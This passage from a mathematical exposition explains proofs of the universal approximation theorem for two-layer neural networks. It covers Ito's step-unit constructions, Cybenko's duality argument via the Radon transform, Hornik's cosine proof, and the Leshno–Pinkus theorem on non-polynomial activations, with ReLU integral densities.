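Other densities represent the same function, but none has a smaller total weight. Adding to g a function that takes equal values at (ω, t) and (−ω, −t) changes the sum only by a constant, because the two mirrored units always add up to the same number. Such an addition can't reduce the total weight, since g takes opposite values at the two points. Dus (2026), in *Linear Inversion and Radon Measure Representations for Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proves more generally that, for a family of activations that includes the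 step and the ReLU, an explicit filter gives the smallest total weight among all representations that put no weight on any set of directions with zero area.

### A finite sum that holds on all of space

A good approximation on a ball can fail far outside it. In the Gaussian example, 81 directions gave an error of only about 0.003 at distance 2 along the polar axis. Nine of those directions are perpendicular to the axis, so their ridges run parallel to it and keep their full height along its whole length. The cells of these nine directions cover 17% of the sphere, so the sum tends to 0.17 far out along the axis, although f tends to zero. With nine directions in total, the sum tends to 0.5. For every odd k the limit is sin(π/(2k)), so a finer grid reduces it. For even k, no chosen direction is perpendicular to this axis, and the sum does tend to zero along it, but the same problem appears along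 any line perpendicular to a chosen direction.

Errors of step units can pile up in the same way, since each unit affects an entire half-space. Ito proved that a suitable partition prevents this. For every rapidly decreasing continuous function f on R^d and every ε > 0, some finite sum of step units lies within ε of f at every point of R^d. (Rapidly decreasing means that f decays faster than any power of 1/|x|.) After replacing f by a nearby Schwartz function, we start from its integral representation and choose T so large that the part of the density with |t| > T has a negligible total weight. We discard this part. Then we cut the remaining set of pairs (ω, t) into N small tiles, choose a pair (ω_k, t_k) in each, and let one unit do the work of the whole tile:

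a_k = integral of g over tile k, with the unit H(ω_k·x − t_k).

At a given x, this replacement causes an error only for pairs (ω, t) whose own unit and chosen unit have different values. The total error at x is at most the integral of |g| over these pairs. It remains to show that the set of these pairs has small measure for every x.

At first sight, large distances look dangerous. If directions in one tile differ by at most δ and offsets by at most τ, then ω·x can vary within the tile by Rδ, where R = |x|. A mismatched pair must satisfy

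|ω·x − t| ≤ Rδ + τ,

and the right-hand side grows with R. But when R is large, few directions have a value of ω·x anywhere near [−T, T], and the two effects cancel. To see this in three dimensions, fix t and divide the inequality by R. The cosine of the angle between ω and x must lie within δ + τ/R of t/R. By Archimedes' theorem on spherical bands, the directions that satisfy this have area at most 4π(δ + τ/R). For R ≥ 1, integrating over t from −T to T gives at most

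8πT(δ + τ),

which no longer contains R. For R < 1, each direction leaves an interval of mismatched offsets of length at most 2(δ + τ), which gives 8π(δ + τ) in all. Since g is bounded, making the tiles small makes the error small everywhere at once.

Ito describes the dangerous pairs geometrically. If a hyperplane passes through x, the foot of the perpendicular from the origin to it lies on the sphere that has the segment from the origin to x as a diameter. Only tiles that meet this sphere can cause errors. Ito doesn't calculate how fine the partition must be or estimate the error, as Ciesielski and colleagues point out. Kainen and colleagues later gave a more explicit version of the argument in every dimension.

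The partition also limits the size of the output weights. Each |a_k| is at most the integral of |g| over its tile, so the sum of all |a_k| is at most the total weight of the density. The Gaussian in three dimensions can therefore be approximated to any precision by networks whose output weights have absolute values summing to at most 3.79. Instead of using a partition, one can scale |g| to a probability distribution and draw the units from it at random.

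Uniform error is essential in this theorem. With two or more inputs, a finite network that is not identically zero cannot tend to zero in every direction, because each unit is constant along a hyperplane. The network's mean-square distance from a rapidly decreasing function, taken over the whole space, is therefore infinite even if the error is tiny at every point. The function must also be restricted, since, for example, no finite sum of step units stays close to e^x on the whole line.

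Ito's result for step units extends from rapidly decreasing functions to all continuous functions that tend to zero at infinity, because these can be uniformly approximated by smooth functions that vanish outside a ball. van Nuland (2023), in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, proves the same for every continuous, non-polynomial activation that behaves like a polynomial near −∞ and near ∞. His proof also begins with backprojection. He shows that sums over equally spaced directions in the plane converge uniformly on all of R² when the profile has bounded slope and vanishes outside an interval.

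### Sigmoids without steepening

The usual passage from steps to sigmoids needs large inner weights. Ito found a way to keep every inner weight vector at length one. He averages a step unit over random shifts y of the input, drawn from a probability distribution μ that is the same in all directions:

σ(ω·x − t) = average of H(ω·(x − y) − t).

The result is a sigmoid σ that is the same for every ω. Averaging the whole integral representation over these shifts turns each step on the right into a sigmoid, leaves the density g unchanged, and replaces f on the left with a blurred copy of itself. So the same g that represents f with steps represents the blurred f with sigmoids. Finite sums behave in the same way, because averaging cannot increase the largest error.

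To represent f itself, we find a function v whose blurred version is f and use the density of v. The Fourier transform turns blurring into multiplication by μ̂, so v̂ = f̂/μ̂. Ito requires μ̂ to be smooth and to fall no faster than some power of the frequency. Then v is a Schwartz function whenever f is.

One of his distributions has density proportional to e^(−|x|). In three dimensions, μ̂(ξ) = (1 + |ξ|²)^(−2), and the sigmoid works out as (2 − t)e^t/4 for t ≤ 0 and 1 − (2 + t)e^(−t)/4 for t ≥ 0. Dividing by μ̂ means applying (1 − Δ)² to f, where Δ is the Laplacian. The new density is

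g − 2∂_t²g + ∂_t⁴g.

The inner weights now have length one, but the output weights are larger as a result. For the Gaussian, the fourth derivative contributes a total weight proportional to a⁴, so a narrow bump needs large output weights. With steps, the width of the bump did not affect the total weight.

The logistic function fails Ito's condition. Its slope has Fourier transform πr/sinh(πr), which falls exponentially with the frequency r, so the division can produce a v̂ that grows without limit. We can still approximate f if we first remove its frequencies above a high cut-off, which changes a Schwartz function only slightly. v̂ is then bounded, but the density's component at frequency 5 must be about 200,000 times as large as for step units.

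## How can the theorem be proved without constructing a network?

Carroll and Dickinson proved the theorem by building a network for each function. Cybenko instead assumed that some continuous function on the cube [0,1]^d is at least a fixed distance from every network, and derived a contradiction.

### An invisible measure

Let S be the set of all two-layer networks of any width with a given continuous activation σ. S is a linear space, because the sum of two networks is a network containing the units of both. It would not be a linear space if the width were fixed, as Berzal (2026) notes in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*. In ordinary space, a set of vectors fails to span the space exactly when some non-zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. Cybenko's proof uses the analogous fact for continuous functions, which requires two theorems of functional analysis.

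The first is the Hahn–Banach theorem. If a linear space of continuous functions is not dense, some continuous linear functional is zero on that space but not on every continuous function. A linear functional L assigns a number to each function so that L(f + g) = L(f) + L(g) and L(cf) = cL(f).

The second is the Riesz representation theorem. Every continuous linear functional on the continuous functions on a compact set K has the form L(f) = ∫ f dμ, where μ is a finite signed measure. We can think of μ as a distribution of electric charge over K, which may include point charges. The total charge in each region may be positive, negative or zero.

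If the networks are not dense, there is therefore a non-zero μ such that

∫ σ(w·x − b) dμ(x) = 0 for every w and b.

Cybenko calls σ discriminatory if the zero measure is the only measure against which every unit σ(w·x + b) integrates to zero, so it remains to prove that every continuous sigmoid is discriminatory.

A restricted network shows what an invisible measure looks like. Suppose that d = 2 and that each unit may use only one of the two inputs. Put charges of +1 at the corners (0,0) and (1,1) of the unit square, and −1 at (1,0) and (0,1). A unit that uses only x_1 has the same value at (0,0) as at (0,1), and the same value at (1,0) as at (1,1), so the charges cancel. Units that use only x_2 behave likewise. But the function x_1x_2 has integral 1, because it is zero at every corner except (1,1). If a restricted network g is within ε of x_1x_2, then

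1 = ∫ (x_1x_2 − g) dμ ≤ 4ε,

and the error is at least ¼. The function (x_1 + x_2)/2 − ¼ has exactly this error, so four charges were enough to find the smallest possible one.

### From sigmoids to half-spaces

Now let σ be a continuous sigmoid, with no restriction on w, and let μ be invisible. Cybenko makes the sigmoid steeper while holding its value on the boundary w·x = b fixed. As s → ∞, the unit

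σ(s(w·x − b) + φ)

tends to 1 where w·x > b and to 0 where w·x < b, and it equals σ(φ) on the boundary for every s. These functions are all bounded by the same constant, so the bounded convergence theorem lets us take the limit inside the integral:

μ(w·x > b) + σ(φ) μ(w·x = b) = 0.

This holds for every φ, and σ takes at least two different values, so both measures must be zero. Therefore μ is zero on every hyperplane and every half-space.

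If μ had no negative part, the proof would be finished, since some half-space contains the whole cube, which would then have total mass zero. With a signed measure, positive and negative charges can cancel inside each half-space. The four charges above cancel for every horizontal or vertical boundary, and fail to cancel only when a slanted boundary cuts off a corner. As with the inversion formula, the proof needs infinitely many directions.

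For any fixed vector ξ, the product ξ·x stays within a bounded interval on the cube, so a staircase function of ξ·x can approximate cos(ξ·x) to within any ε > 0. The staircase is a weighted sum of indicator functions of half-spaces, and μ integrates each of these to zero. The integral of cos(ξ·x) against μ therefore has absolute value at most ε times the total charge, counted without sign. Since ε was arbitrary, the integral is zero, and the same argument works for sin(ξ·x). The Fourier transform of μ is therefore zero at every ξ. Finite weighted sums of these sines and cosines can approximate any continuous function on the cube, so μ integrates every continuous function to zero. This contradicts the choice of L and proves the theorem.

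*A note on Cybenko's Universal Approximation Theorem* (Wang, 2025) describes a mistake in the staircase step of Cybenko's printed proof. Cybenko approximates the waves on the whole real line instead of a bounded interval. A staircase with finitely many steps is eventually constant, while the sine keeps swinging between −1 and 1, so the error cannot be less than 1. Wang thought the mistake "might not be easily fixable", but Berzal, citing a correction by Cybenko, fixes it by restricting the argument to the values that w·x takes on the cube. Another way to deal with such mistakes is to have a computer check the proof. *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (2025) does this for a constructive proof, using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

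### The Cramér–Wold theorem

A signed measure μ on the cube must be zero if it vanishes on all half-spaces. Wang also asked about this, and guessed that μ could probably be nonzero because half-spaces are so large. The proof uses Harald Cramér and Herman Wold's 1936 theorem that the values of a probability measure on half-spaces determine the measure. The positive and negative parts of μ agree on every half-space, so they have the same total mass, because some half-space contains the whole cube. If that mass is zero, then μ = 0. Otherwise, rescaling both parts to total mass 1 gives probability measures that agree on every half-space. By the theorem they are equal, so μ = 0.

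This is a fact about the Radon transform. Boman and Lindskog (2008), in *Support theorems for the Radon transform and Cramér-Wold theorems*, write the measure of a half-space as an integral over parallel hyperplanes. If μ has density f, then

μ(ω·x < p) = ∫_{−∞}^{p} Rf(ω, t) dt.

If the left side is zero for every p, then its derivative Rf(ω, p) is also zero, and f = 0 by the Fourier slice theorem, as before. The same argument works for a measure μ without a density, where Rμ(ω, ·) is the one-dimensional measure that gives the charge at each offset in direction ω. The Radon transform is therefore injective on finite signed measures, meaning that different measures have different transforms. Cybenko's last step is another form of the slice theorem, since it computes the Fourier transform of μ in each direction from the charges at each offset in that direction.

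Lyons and Zumbrun (2016), in *A Calculus Proof of the Cramér-Wold Theorem*, prove the same result without Fourier transforms. They use a way of measuring sets of half-spaces, due to Crofton, in which the half-spaces that contain exactly one of two points x and y have total measure |x − y|. Suppose that μ vanishes on every half-space. For a fixed y, each half-space and its complement separate y from a set of points x with total charge zero. Adding up over all half-spaces gives

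∫ |x − y| dμ(x) = 0 for every y.

In three dimensions, the Laplacian of |x − y| with respect to y is 2/|x − y|, and a second Laplacian gives −8π times a unit point charge at x. Applying both to the integral gives −8πμ = 0. Other odd dimensions need a different number of Laplacians, and an even-dimensional space can be treated as a subspace of the next odd-dimensional one. Lyons and Zumbrun note that their formula resembles Radon's inversion formula. They credit Alfréd Rényi with first noticing, in 1952, that Cramér and Wold had generalised the injectivity results of Radon and others.

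### Density and injectivity

The argument so far runs from invisible measures to density, but the converse also holds. Suppose that the networks are dense and μ is invisible to every unit. Then μ integrates every network to zero. Any continuous f is within ε of some network, so its integral is at most ε times the total charge, and therefore zero. *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (2023) uses this direction to deduce that an activation is discriminatory from the density of its networks. Together the two directions give a duality:

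> Two-layer networks with a continuous activation σ are dense in the continuous functions on K exactly when no non-zero finite signed measure on K gives every unit an integral of zero.

For step units, we can see the link with the previous section's construction by integrating an infinitely wide network against μ and exchanging the order of integration:

∫ [∫∫ g(ω, t) H(ω·x − t) dt dω] dμ(x) = ∫∫ g(ω, t) μ(ω·x ≥ t) dt dω.

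On the left, a density g produces a function, and on the right, a measure μ produces its half-space values. The two operations are related like a matrix and its transpose. The columns of a matrix span the whole space exactly when the transpose sends no non-zero vector to zero. We can check this without solving a system of equations, which we would have to do to write a particular vector as a combination of the columns.

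The existence proof needs only the injectivity of the Radon transform, while the construction needs its inverse. Cybenko's argument does not use the filter |r|^(d−1), which appears in the inverse and determines the output weights, so his proof requires no smoothness of f and gives no information about the weights. Backprojection, which assembles the network, is far from injective, but this does not affect the proof. Unser emphasises that backprojection sends a huge space of functions to zero, which is why a function has many densities.

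### A proof by cosines

Hornik and colleagues avoided measures by using the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. The theorem applies to a family of continuous functions on a compact set that is closed under addition, multiplication and scaling by constants. Such a family is dense if, for any two distinct points, some function in it takes different values at them, and if, at every point, some function in it is nonzero.

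Networks of logistic units are not closed under multiplication, since the product of two such units is generally not a finite sum of them. Cosine units do have this property, because

cos a · cos b = ½[cos(a + b) + cos(a − b)].

(Hornik and colleagues' appendix omits the ½ and has a minus sign between the two terms.) If a and b are weighted sums of the inputs plus constants, so are a + b and a − b. The other conditions are easy to check, so networks of cosine units are dense.

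It remains to build cosines from the given activation, which Hornik and colleagues call a squashing function. It must rise from 0 to 1 without ever decreasing, but it may jump. They first use a special one, due to Gallant and White, which equals 0 up to −π/2, (1 + sin t)/2 from there to π/2, and 1 afterwards. If q denotes this function, then

sin t = 2q(t) − 1 − 2q(t − π) for −π/2 ≤ t ≤ 3π/2.

Each additional half-wave requires one more copy of q, with weight 2 or −2, so finitely many copies reproduce a sine or cosine exactly on any bounded interval. Copies of the given squashing function can then approximate q by the staircase method from the one-input case.

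For example, on the unit square, cos(πx_1)cos(πx_2) equals half the sum of cos(π(x_1 + x_2)) and cos(π(x_1 − x_2)). Across the square, each of these two cosines rises by 2 once and falls by 2 once. A staircase with ten levels, 0.2 apart, stays within 0.1 of the cosine and needs nine steps up and nine down. The network therefore has 36 step units and a constant, and its error is at most 0.1. With more inputs, this method needs many more units, because a product of d cosines becomes a sum of 2^(d−1) cosines, each with its own direction.

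The two existence proofs use the same chain of approximations in opposite directions. Hornik and colleagues approximate a continuous function by cosines and the cosines by squashing functions. Cybenko starts with a measure against which every sigmoid integrates to zero, and shows that the same holds for steps, then for cosines, and finally for every continuous function. He remarks that his proof implicitly uses the density of sums of sines and cosines. Integrating against a measure makes it easier to pass from sigmoids to steps, because the integrals converge even though steep sigmoids do not approach a step uniformly.

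### What each proof provides

Cybenko's version allows sigmoids that go up and down on their way from 0 to 1. Hornik and colleagues require non-decreasing sigmoids, but their theorem gives a small uniform error even for step units. Cybenko's duality argument applies to the space of continuous functions, which does not include step functions. For discontinuous sigmoids, he therefore measures error by the average of |f − g| over the cube and replaces signed measures with bounded functions.

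The first half of Cybenko's proof works for units of almost any kind, because it uses nothing about σ except continuity. He gives an example without ridge functions, using a rectangular box of fixed size in R^d that can be moved and rotated. Sums of multiples of the indicator functions of such boxes can approximate every integrable function on R^d, with the error measured by the integral of |f − g|. Discs of radius 1 in the plane do not have this property. The wave cos(ρx_1), with ρ ≈ 3.83, integrates to zero over every such disc, so sums of multiples of their indicator functions cannot approximate an integrable function whose product with the wave has a nonzero integral. *Universal approximation theorem for neural networks* (2024) extends the Stone–Weierstrass method from lists of d numbers to inputs from general topological vector spaces, which include spaces of functions. Such a space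 must have enough continuous linear functionals to distinguish any two inputs.

As Bandeira and colleagues point out, Cybenko's proof doesn't give the weights or the number of units, though he suspected that most approximation problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms". Hornik and colleagues' proof is explicit once the cosines are known, but the Stone–Weierstrass theorem only guarantees that suitable cosines exist, and the proof leaves the number of units open. The Radon construction gives the weights, the number of units and an error bound. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) lists another explicit method, a constructive proof by Chui and Li, who used ridge functions and later published an algorithm.

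## Which activation functions make the theorem true?

The proofs so far used steps or sigmoids. Cybenko's duality argument requires only that no non-zero measure integrates every unit to zero. *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (Hornik, 1991) shows that every continuous, bounded and nonconstant σ has this property and is therefore universal, meaning that its two-layer networks are dense in the continuous functions on every compact set. Unlike a sigmoid, such a σ need not have limits at ±∞, so it can be a function like sin t that oscillates forever.

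His proof takes an invisible measure μ and considers the one-dimensional measure Rμ(ω, ·) for each direction ω. Blurring this measure with a Gaussian gives an ordinary function p(t) without losing information. Since μ is invisible, σ integrates to zero against every stretched and shifted copy p(αt − y). If p were not zero, a theorem of Fourier analysis shows that sums of these copies could approximate every integrable function with total integral zero. σ would then integrate to zero against all such functions, including a narrow bump at one point minus an equal bump at another. The averages of σ near any two points would therefore agree, and σ would be constant. Since σ is not constant, p is zero, so Rμ(ω, ·) is zero for every ω and μ = 0.

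The argument needs a bounded σ because its integrals against arbitrary integrable functions must exist. The ReLU is unbounded, but Hornik points out that some finite sum of units being bounded and nonconstant is enough. ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 and stays there, is such a sum. He also notes that the exponential function works and that polynomials never do, and he leaves open whether σ must be continuous.

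### The theorem of Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken

Two years later, Leshno and colleagues found the exact boundary:

> Let σ be piecewise continuous and locally bounded. Two-layer networks with activation σ are dense in the continuous functions on every compact set exactly when σ is not a polynomial.

A function is locally bounded if it is bounded on every finite interval. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives an example and a counterexample. The function that equals 0 for t ≤ 0 and sin(1/t) for t > 0 is locally bounded, although it has no limit as t decreases to 0. The function 1/t is not, because it is unbounded near 0.

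Polynomial activation functions fail because adding units cannot raise the network's degree. If σ has degree m, then σ(w·x − b) is a polynomial of degree at most m in the coordinates of x, and so is any sum of such units. With one input, the function cos((m + 1)πx), which m step units could not approximate, alternates between 1 and −1 at m + 2 points. A network with error below 1 would have to change sign m + 1 times, but a non-zero polynomial of degree at most m has at most m zeros. The error is therefore at least 1 at every width, whereas with step units we could reduce it by adding more. For σ(t) = t², the best approximation to x³ on [−1,1] is 3x/4, with an error of ¼. Two units are enough to achieve this, and adding more does not reduce the error.

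With a non-linear polynomial activation, adding hidden layers raises the degree of the polynomials a network can compute, but any fixed number of layers still limits that degree. *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks* (2019) shows that networks with these activations are universal if their depth can grow without bound.

### The proof for smooth activations

Suppose now that σ has derivatives of every order and is not a polynomial. We write a unit as σ(w·x + β), where β = −b is the threshold with its sign changed, usually known as the bias. Let w = λω and t = ω·x. Each derivative with respect to λ brings out a factor t, so k derivatives at λ = 0 give

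t^k σ^(k)(β),

where σ^(k) is the k-th derivative of σ. This is a constant times the k-th power of ω·x.

Networks can come as close as we like to these derivatives. For k = 1, the difference [σ(ht + β) − σ(β)]/h is a network with two units. By Taylor's theorem, it differs from tσ′(β) by at most ½ht² times the largest value of |σ″| between β and β + ht. On a compact set K, t is bounded, so the error goes to zero uniformly as h does. For general k, the k-th difference

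h^(−k) · [σ(kht + β) − k σ((k − 1)ht + β) + … ± σ(β)],

with binomial coefficients and alternating signs, tends to t^k σ^(k)(β). It uses k + 1 units.

To isolate t^k, we divide by σ^(k)(β), so σ^(k)(β) must be nonzero. For each k there is a suitable β, since a function whose k-th derivative is zero everywhere is a polynomial. Hutter, following a 1999 survey by Allan Pinkus, uses the stronger fact that the same β works for every k. This follows from a theorem of Corominas and Sunyer i Balaguer, who proved that a smooth function is a polynomial if at every point at least one of its derivatives is zero.

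We now have every power of ω·x, in every direction ω. These powers span all polynomials in d variables. In the plane, for example,

x_1x_2 = ¼[(x_1 + x_2)² − (x_1 − x_2)²].

In general, the powers (w·x)^k span the polynomials whose terms all have degree k. If they did not, some non-zero linear functional on those polynomials would vanish on every (w·x)^k. Expanding (w·x)^k and applying the functional term by term gives a polynomial in w that is zero for every w. Its coefficients are then all zero, so the functional vanishes on every monomial of degree k, which contradicts the assumption that it is non-zero. This is Cybenko's duality argument in a finite-dimensional space.

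To finish the proof, we use Weierstrass's theorem to get a polynomial within ε/2 of f on K. We write it as a finite sum of powers (ω·x)^k and choose h so small that replacing these powers with the differences adds an error of at most ε/2.

*GT Deep Learning* (Perrollaz, 2026) shortens the argument by differentiating σ(w·x + β) with respect to each coordinate of w separately. Differentiating once in w_1 and once in w_2 at w = 0 gives x_1x_2 σ″(β) directly, so the spanning step is unnecessary.

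### The square from three units

For k = 2, we can centre the difference at zero. With one input, three units with inner weights h, 0 and −h give

x² ≈ [σ(β + hx) − 2σ(β) + σ(β − hx)] / (h²σ″(β)).

The terms proportional to x cancel, and the leading error is h²x⁴σ^(4)(β)/(12σ″(β)). For the logistic function with β = 1, σ″(β) is about −0.091, and the largest error on [−1,1] is about 0.028 for h = 0.5 and 0.0011 for h = 0.1. The output is what remains after large terms nearly cancel. At h = 0.1 the three output weights are about −1,100, 2,200 and −1,100, and their magnitudes grow like 1/h² as h shrinks.

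The staircase used very steep units, each of which changed mainly near one threshold. In this network, the units' arguments stay within h of β over the whole interval, so the units are almost flat, and the network magnifies the slight curvature of σ near β. The proof therefore uses only a small piece of the graph of σ, and Hutter notes that it still works even if σ is smooth and non-polynomial only on some interval.

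The number of units also stays the same as the error shrinks. *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* (2020) gives the binomial coefficient "d + m choose m" as a sufficient number of units for approximating any polynomial of degree m in d inputs to any precision. That is 3 units for quadratics in one variable and 66 for quadratics in ten. This depends on σ being smooth. With three ReLU units, for example, the output on [−1,1] consists of at most four straight-line pieces. At least one piece has length ½ or more, and somewhere on that piece the output differs from x² by at least 1/32.

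### Smoothing the step and the ReLU

The difference formula fails for the ReLU. If β is not zero, ReLU(β + hx) is a straight line for small h, so the second difference is zero. If β = 0, the second difference is h|x|, which is not close to a multiple of x².

Leshno and colleagues therefore smooth σ first. Let φ be a smooth bump that vanishes outside a short interval and has integral 1, and define the convolution

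σ_φ(t) = ∫ σ(t − y) φ(y) dy.

This is an average of shifted copies of σ, much like the average with which Ito turned steps into sigmoids. It has derivatives of every order, because we can move the shift from σ to φ and differentiate φ instead. Replacing the integral by a sum over closely spaced points y_j gives

σ_φ(t) ≈ Σ_j φ(y_j) Δy · σ(t − y_j),

which is a network with activation σ and thresholds y_j. On any bounded interval, the sum converges uniformly to the integral, even if σ has jumps. For a given t, a jump spoils only the few terms for which t − y_j lies close to it, and their combined weight goes to zero with the spacing.

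So networks built from σ can approximate a unit with activation σ_φ, and hence every network of such units. If σ_φ is not a polynomial, the smooth case applies to it, so σ is universal. When σ is the step function, σ_φ is a smooth sigmoid that rises from 0 to 1 across the width of the bump. When σ is the ReLU, σ_φ is a ReLU with a rounded corner, and its second derivative is φ. Both smoothed functions are zero far to the left and positive far to the right, so neither is a polynomial.

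For an arbitrary σ, we must rule out the possibility that σ_φ is a polynomial for every φ. Leshno and colleagues prove that the degrees of these polynomials would then have a common bound m. As the bump φ narrows, σ_φ(t) tends to σ(t) wherever σ is continuous, and a limit of polynomials of degree at most m is also a polynomial of degree at most m. Hence σ would be a polynomial, except perhaps where it is discontinuous. The common bound is essential because polynomials of growing degree can converge to any continuous function, by Weierstrass's theorem.

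### The role of the bias

The theorem fails if we remove the bias from the units. Leshno and colleagues give the example σ(t) = sin t. Without a bias, every unit is an odd function of x, so no sum of units can approximate cos x on [−1,1]. A single unit with a bias can represent it exactly, since sin(x + π/2) = cos x.

The logistic function has the same defect, since σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1. Any network g of logistic units without biases, even with a constant c added, satisfies

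g(1) + g(−1) − 2g(0) = 0.

For x², the same combination equals 2. If g is within ε of x² at these three points, then 2 ≤ 4ε, so the error is at least ½, no better than that of the constant function ½. In the language of the duality, charges of 1, −2 and 1 at the points −1, 0 and 1 are invisible. The three-unit formula fails at β = 0 for the same reason, since σ″(0) = 0. A ReLU network without biases is limited differently, because its output is a straight line along every ray from the origin.

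Some activations don't need a bias. For the exponential function, e^(w·x + β) = e^β e^(w·x), so a bias only rescales the output weight.

The units can also share one bias. In the smooth proof, this can be any β at which no derivative of σ vanishes. For the logistic function, β = 1 works. Each derivative is a non-zero polynomial in σ with integer coefficients, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + e^(−1)) is not a root of any such polynomial, because e is transcendental. Logistic networks in which every bias equals 1 are therefore universal. For units with one input, *approximation theory of the mlp model in neural networks* (Tasdighi Kalat, 2019) summarises a stronger result from Pinkus's survey. The biases may come from any open interval on which σ is smooth and not a polynomial, and the inner weights from any set that contains a sequence of non-zero values tending to zero.

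### What the choice of activation still affects

The theorem holds for the step function, the logistic function, the ReLU and its smooth variants, and many functions that are not used in practice. Leshno and colleagues remark that there is even a continuous σ for which a single unit can approximate any function of one variable. Hornik attributed universality to "the multilayer feedforward architecture itself", but the same architecture with σ(t) = t² can produce only quadratics.

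The activation t² + δ sin t is universal for every δ > 0 but not for δ = 0. When δ is very small, though, it is hardly better in practice than t². For δ = 10^(−6), the sine terms can change the output by at most 10^(−6) times the sum of the absolute output weights |a_k|. Every quadratic differs from x³ by at least ¼ somewhere on [−1, 1], so approximating x³ to within 0.01 requires output weights whose absolute values sum to at least 240,000.

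The choice of activation matters more when the network must also match the derivatives of f, as in some physics and robotics problems. Hornik proved that if a bounded, nonconstant σ has m continuous derivatives, networks that use it can approximate f and all its derivatives up to order m at the same time. Networks of step units cannot match even the first derivative, because their own derivative is zero wherever it exists.

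Hornik warned that his results do not mean that all activations are equally good for learning. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* describes some of the differences. Training adjusts the weights by following derivatives, and the derivative of the logistic function is very small when its input is large, which can slow learning in networks with many layers. This problem is less severe with the ReLU, but a ReLU unit whose input is negative on all the data has derivative zero, so training can no longer change its weights.

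## How does the construction carry over to ReLU and other activations?

Leshno and colleagues' theorem covers the ReLU, but their proof gives no explicit density like the one Ito found for step units. Integrating Ito's formula by parts once more gives such a density.

### The ReLU density

Filtered backprojection writes f(x) as ∫ h(ω, ω·x) dω, and Ito's density for step units is ∂_t h. For each direction ω, an integration by parts gives

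h(ω, s) = ∫_{−∞}^{s} ∂_t h(ω, t) dt = ∫_{−∞}^{s} (s − t) ∂_t²h(ω, t) dt.

The boundary terms vanish because s − t is zero at t = s and ∂_t h falls off faster than 1/|t|. The factor s − t, cut off at t = s, is ReLU(s − t). Setting s = ω·x and integrating over all directions, we get

> f(x) = ∫∫ k(ω, t) ReLU(ω·x − t) dt dω, with k = ∂_t²h.

This holds at every x for every Schwartz function f. The ReLU density is therefore the derivative of the step density with respect to the threshold. Sonoda and Murata (2015) derive this rule formally in *Neural Network with Unbounded Activation Functions is Universal Approximator*, using the fact that the step is the derivative of the ReLU. For odd d, k is a constant times the derivative of Rf of order d + 1.

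For the three-dimensional Gaussian exp(−a²|x|²/2), the density is

k(t) = −a²(a⁴t⁴ − 6a²t² + 3) exp(−a²t²/2)/(4π),

and its total weight is about 7.02a. With step units the total weight was 3.79 for every a. A ReLU unit with an inner weight vector of length one has slope 1, while the sides of the bump have slopes proportional to a, so a narrow bump now needs larger output weights.

On a ball of radius r, we need only the thresholds between −r and r. A unit with t > r is zero on the whole ball. A unit with t < −r never reaches its corner there, so it equals the affine function ω·x − t. Adding up all these affine functions gives

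f(x) = v·x + c + ∫∫_{|t|≤r} k(ω, t) ReLU(ω·x − t) dt dω for |x| ≤ r,

with a fixed vector v and constant c. For each profile, this is Taylor's formula at −r with the integral as remainder. Two units produce the linear term, because ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u. The same identity lets us merge mirrored units. The units at (ω, t) and (−ω, −t) have their corners on the same hyperplane, and we can replace one by the other if we add an affine function. With steps, a constant was enough.

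Further integrations by parts extend the construction to the rectified power unit max(t, 0)^p, for which the density is ∂_t^(p+1) h/p!. Abdeljawad and Grohs (2021), in *Integral representations of shallow neural network with Rectified Power Unit activation function*, obtain the same derivative, of order d + p in Rf, for odd d and odd p. Their formula requires monomial correction terms, whereas the ReLU requires only a linear one.

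### Dividing by the activation's Fourier transform

For a general activation σ and inner weights of length one, we need a density k that satisfies

∫ k(ω, t) σ(s − t) dt = h(ω, s)

for each ω. The left side is a convolution, which the Fourier transform turns into a product, so k̂ = ĥ/σ̂. Away from r = 0, the step has σ̂(r) = 1/(ir) and the ReLU has σ̂(r) = −1/r². Dividing by these amounts to differentiating once or twice.

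Dus proves a theorem of this kind for activations with a corner or a jump. Suppose that σ grows no faster than |t|^m, and that its derivative of order α has a Fourier transform that is smooth, never zero, and decays no faster than some power of the frequency. If α + d ≥ m + 4, the division gives an explicit density for every Schwartz function. For the ReLU, α = 2 and m = 1, so the theorem requires d ≥ 3. This restriction comes from the method of proof, since the integration by parts also works for d = 1 and 2.

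Several relatives of the ReLU meet the conditions, and we can read off their densities:

- The absolute value |t| has density k/2, because its slope jumps by 2 where the ReLU's jumps by 1.
- The leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope c for negative t, has density k/(1 − c).
- The exponential linear unit equals t for t ≥ 0 and e^t − 1 for t < 0. It satisfies σ − σ′ = ReLU − 1, so its density is k − ∂_t k. The constant −1 has no effect because k integrates to zero over t.

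The logistic function, tanh and the softplus log(1 + e^t), a smooth version of the ReLU, do not meet these conditions because their Fourier transforms decay exponentially. The logistic function fails Ito's condition for the same reason. We can avoid this problem by allowing inner weights of any length, since steeper units can supply the high frequencies.

### The formula of Irie and Miyake

Irie and Miyake's integral representation of 1988 uses inner weights of every length. As Funahashi recounts, they found it by analogy with CT. It applies to any integrable activation ψ with ψ̂(1) ≠ 0:

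f(x) = 1/((2π)^d ψ̂(1)) · ∫∫ f̂(w) e^(ib) ψ(w·x − b) db dw,

where w runs over all of R^d. To check it, we substitute t = w·x − b in the inner integral:

∫ ψ(w·x − b) e^(ib) db = e^(iw·x) ∫ ψ(t) e^(−it) dt = e^(iw·x) ψ̂(1).

Shifted copies of ψ, weighted by e^(ib), add up to the wave e^(iw·x), and Fourier inversion expresses f as a combination of these waves. The length of w is the frequency of the wave, and a longer w also makes the units steeper.

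A sigmoid is not integrable, since it does not return to zero. Funahashi therefore used the difference of two shifted sigmoids,

ψ(t) = σ(t/δ + α) − σ(t/δ − α),

which is an integrable bump. He still had to show that ψ̂(1) ≠ 0 for some δ > 0. Changing δ stretches the bump and so moves the frequency at which we evaluate its transform. If ψ̂(1) were zero for every δ, the transform of the bump with δ = 1 would vanish at all frequencies. Then σ(t + α) would equal σ(t − α) for every t, which is impossible for an increasing function that is not constant.

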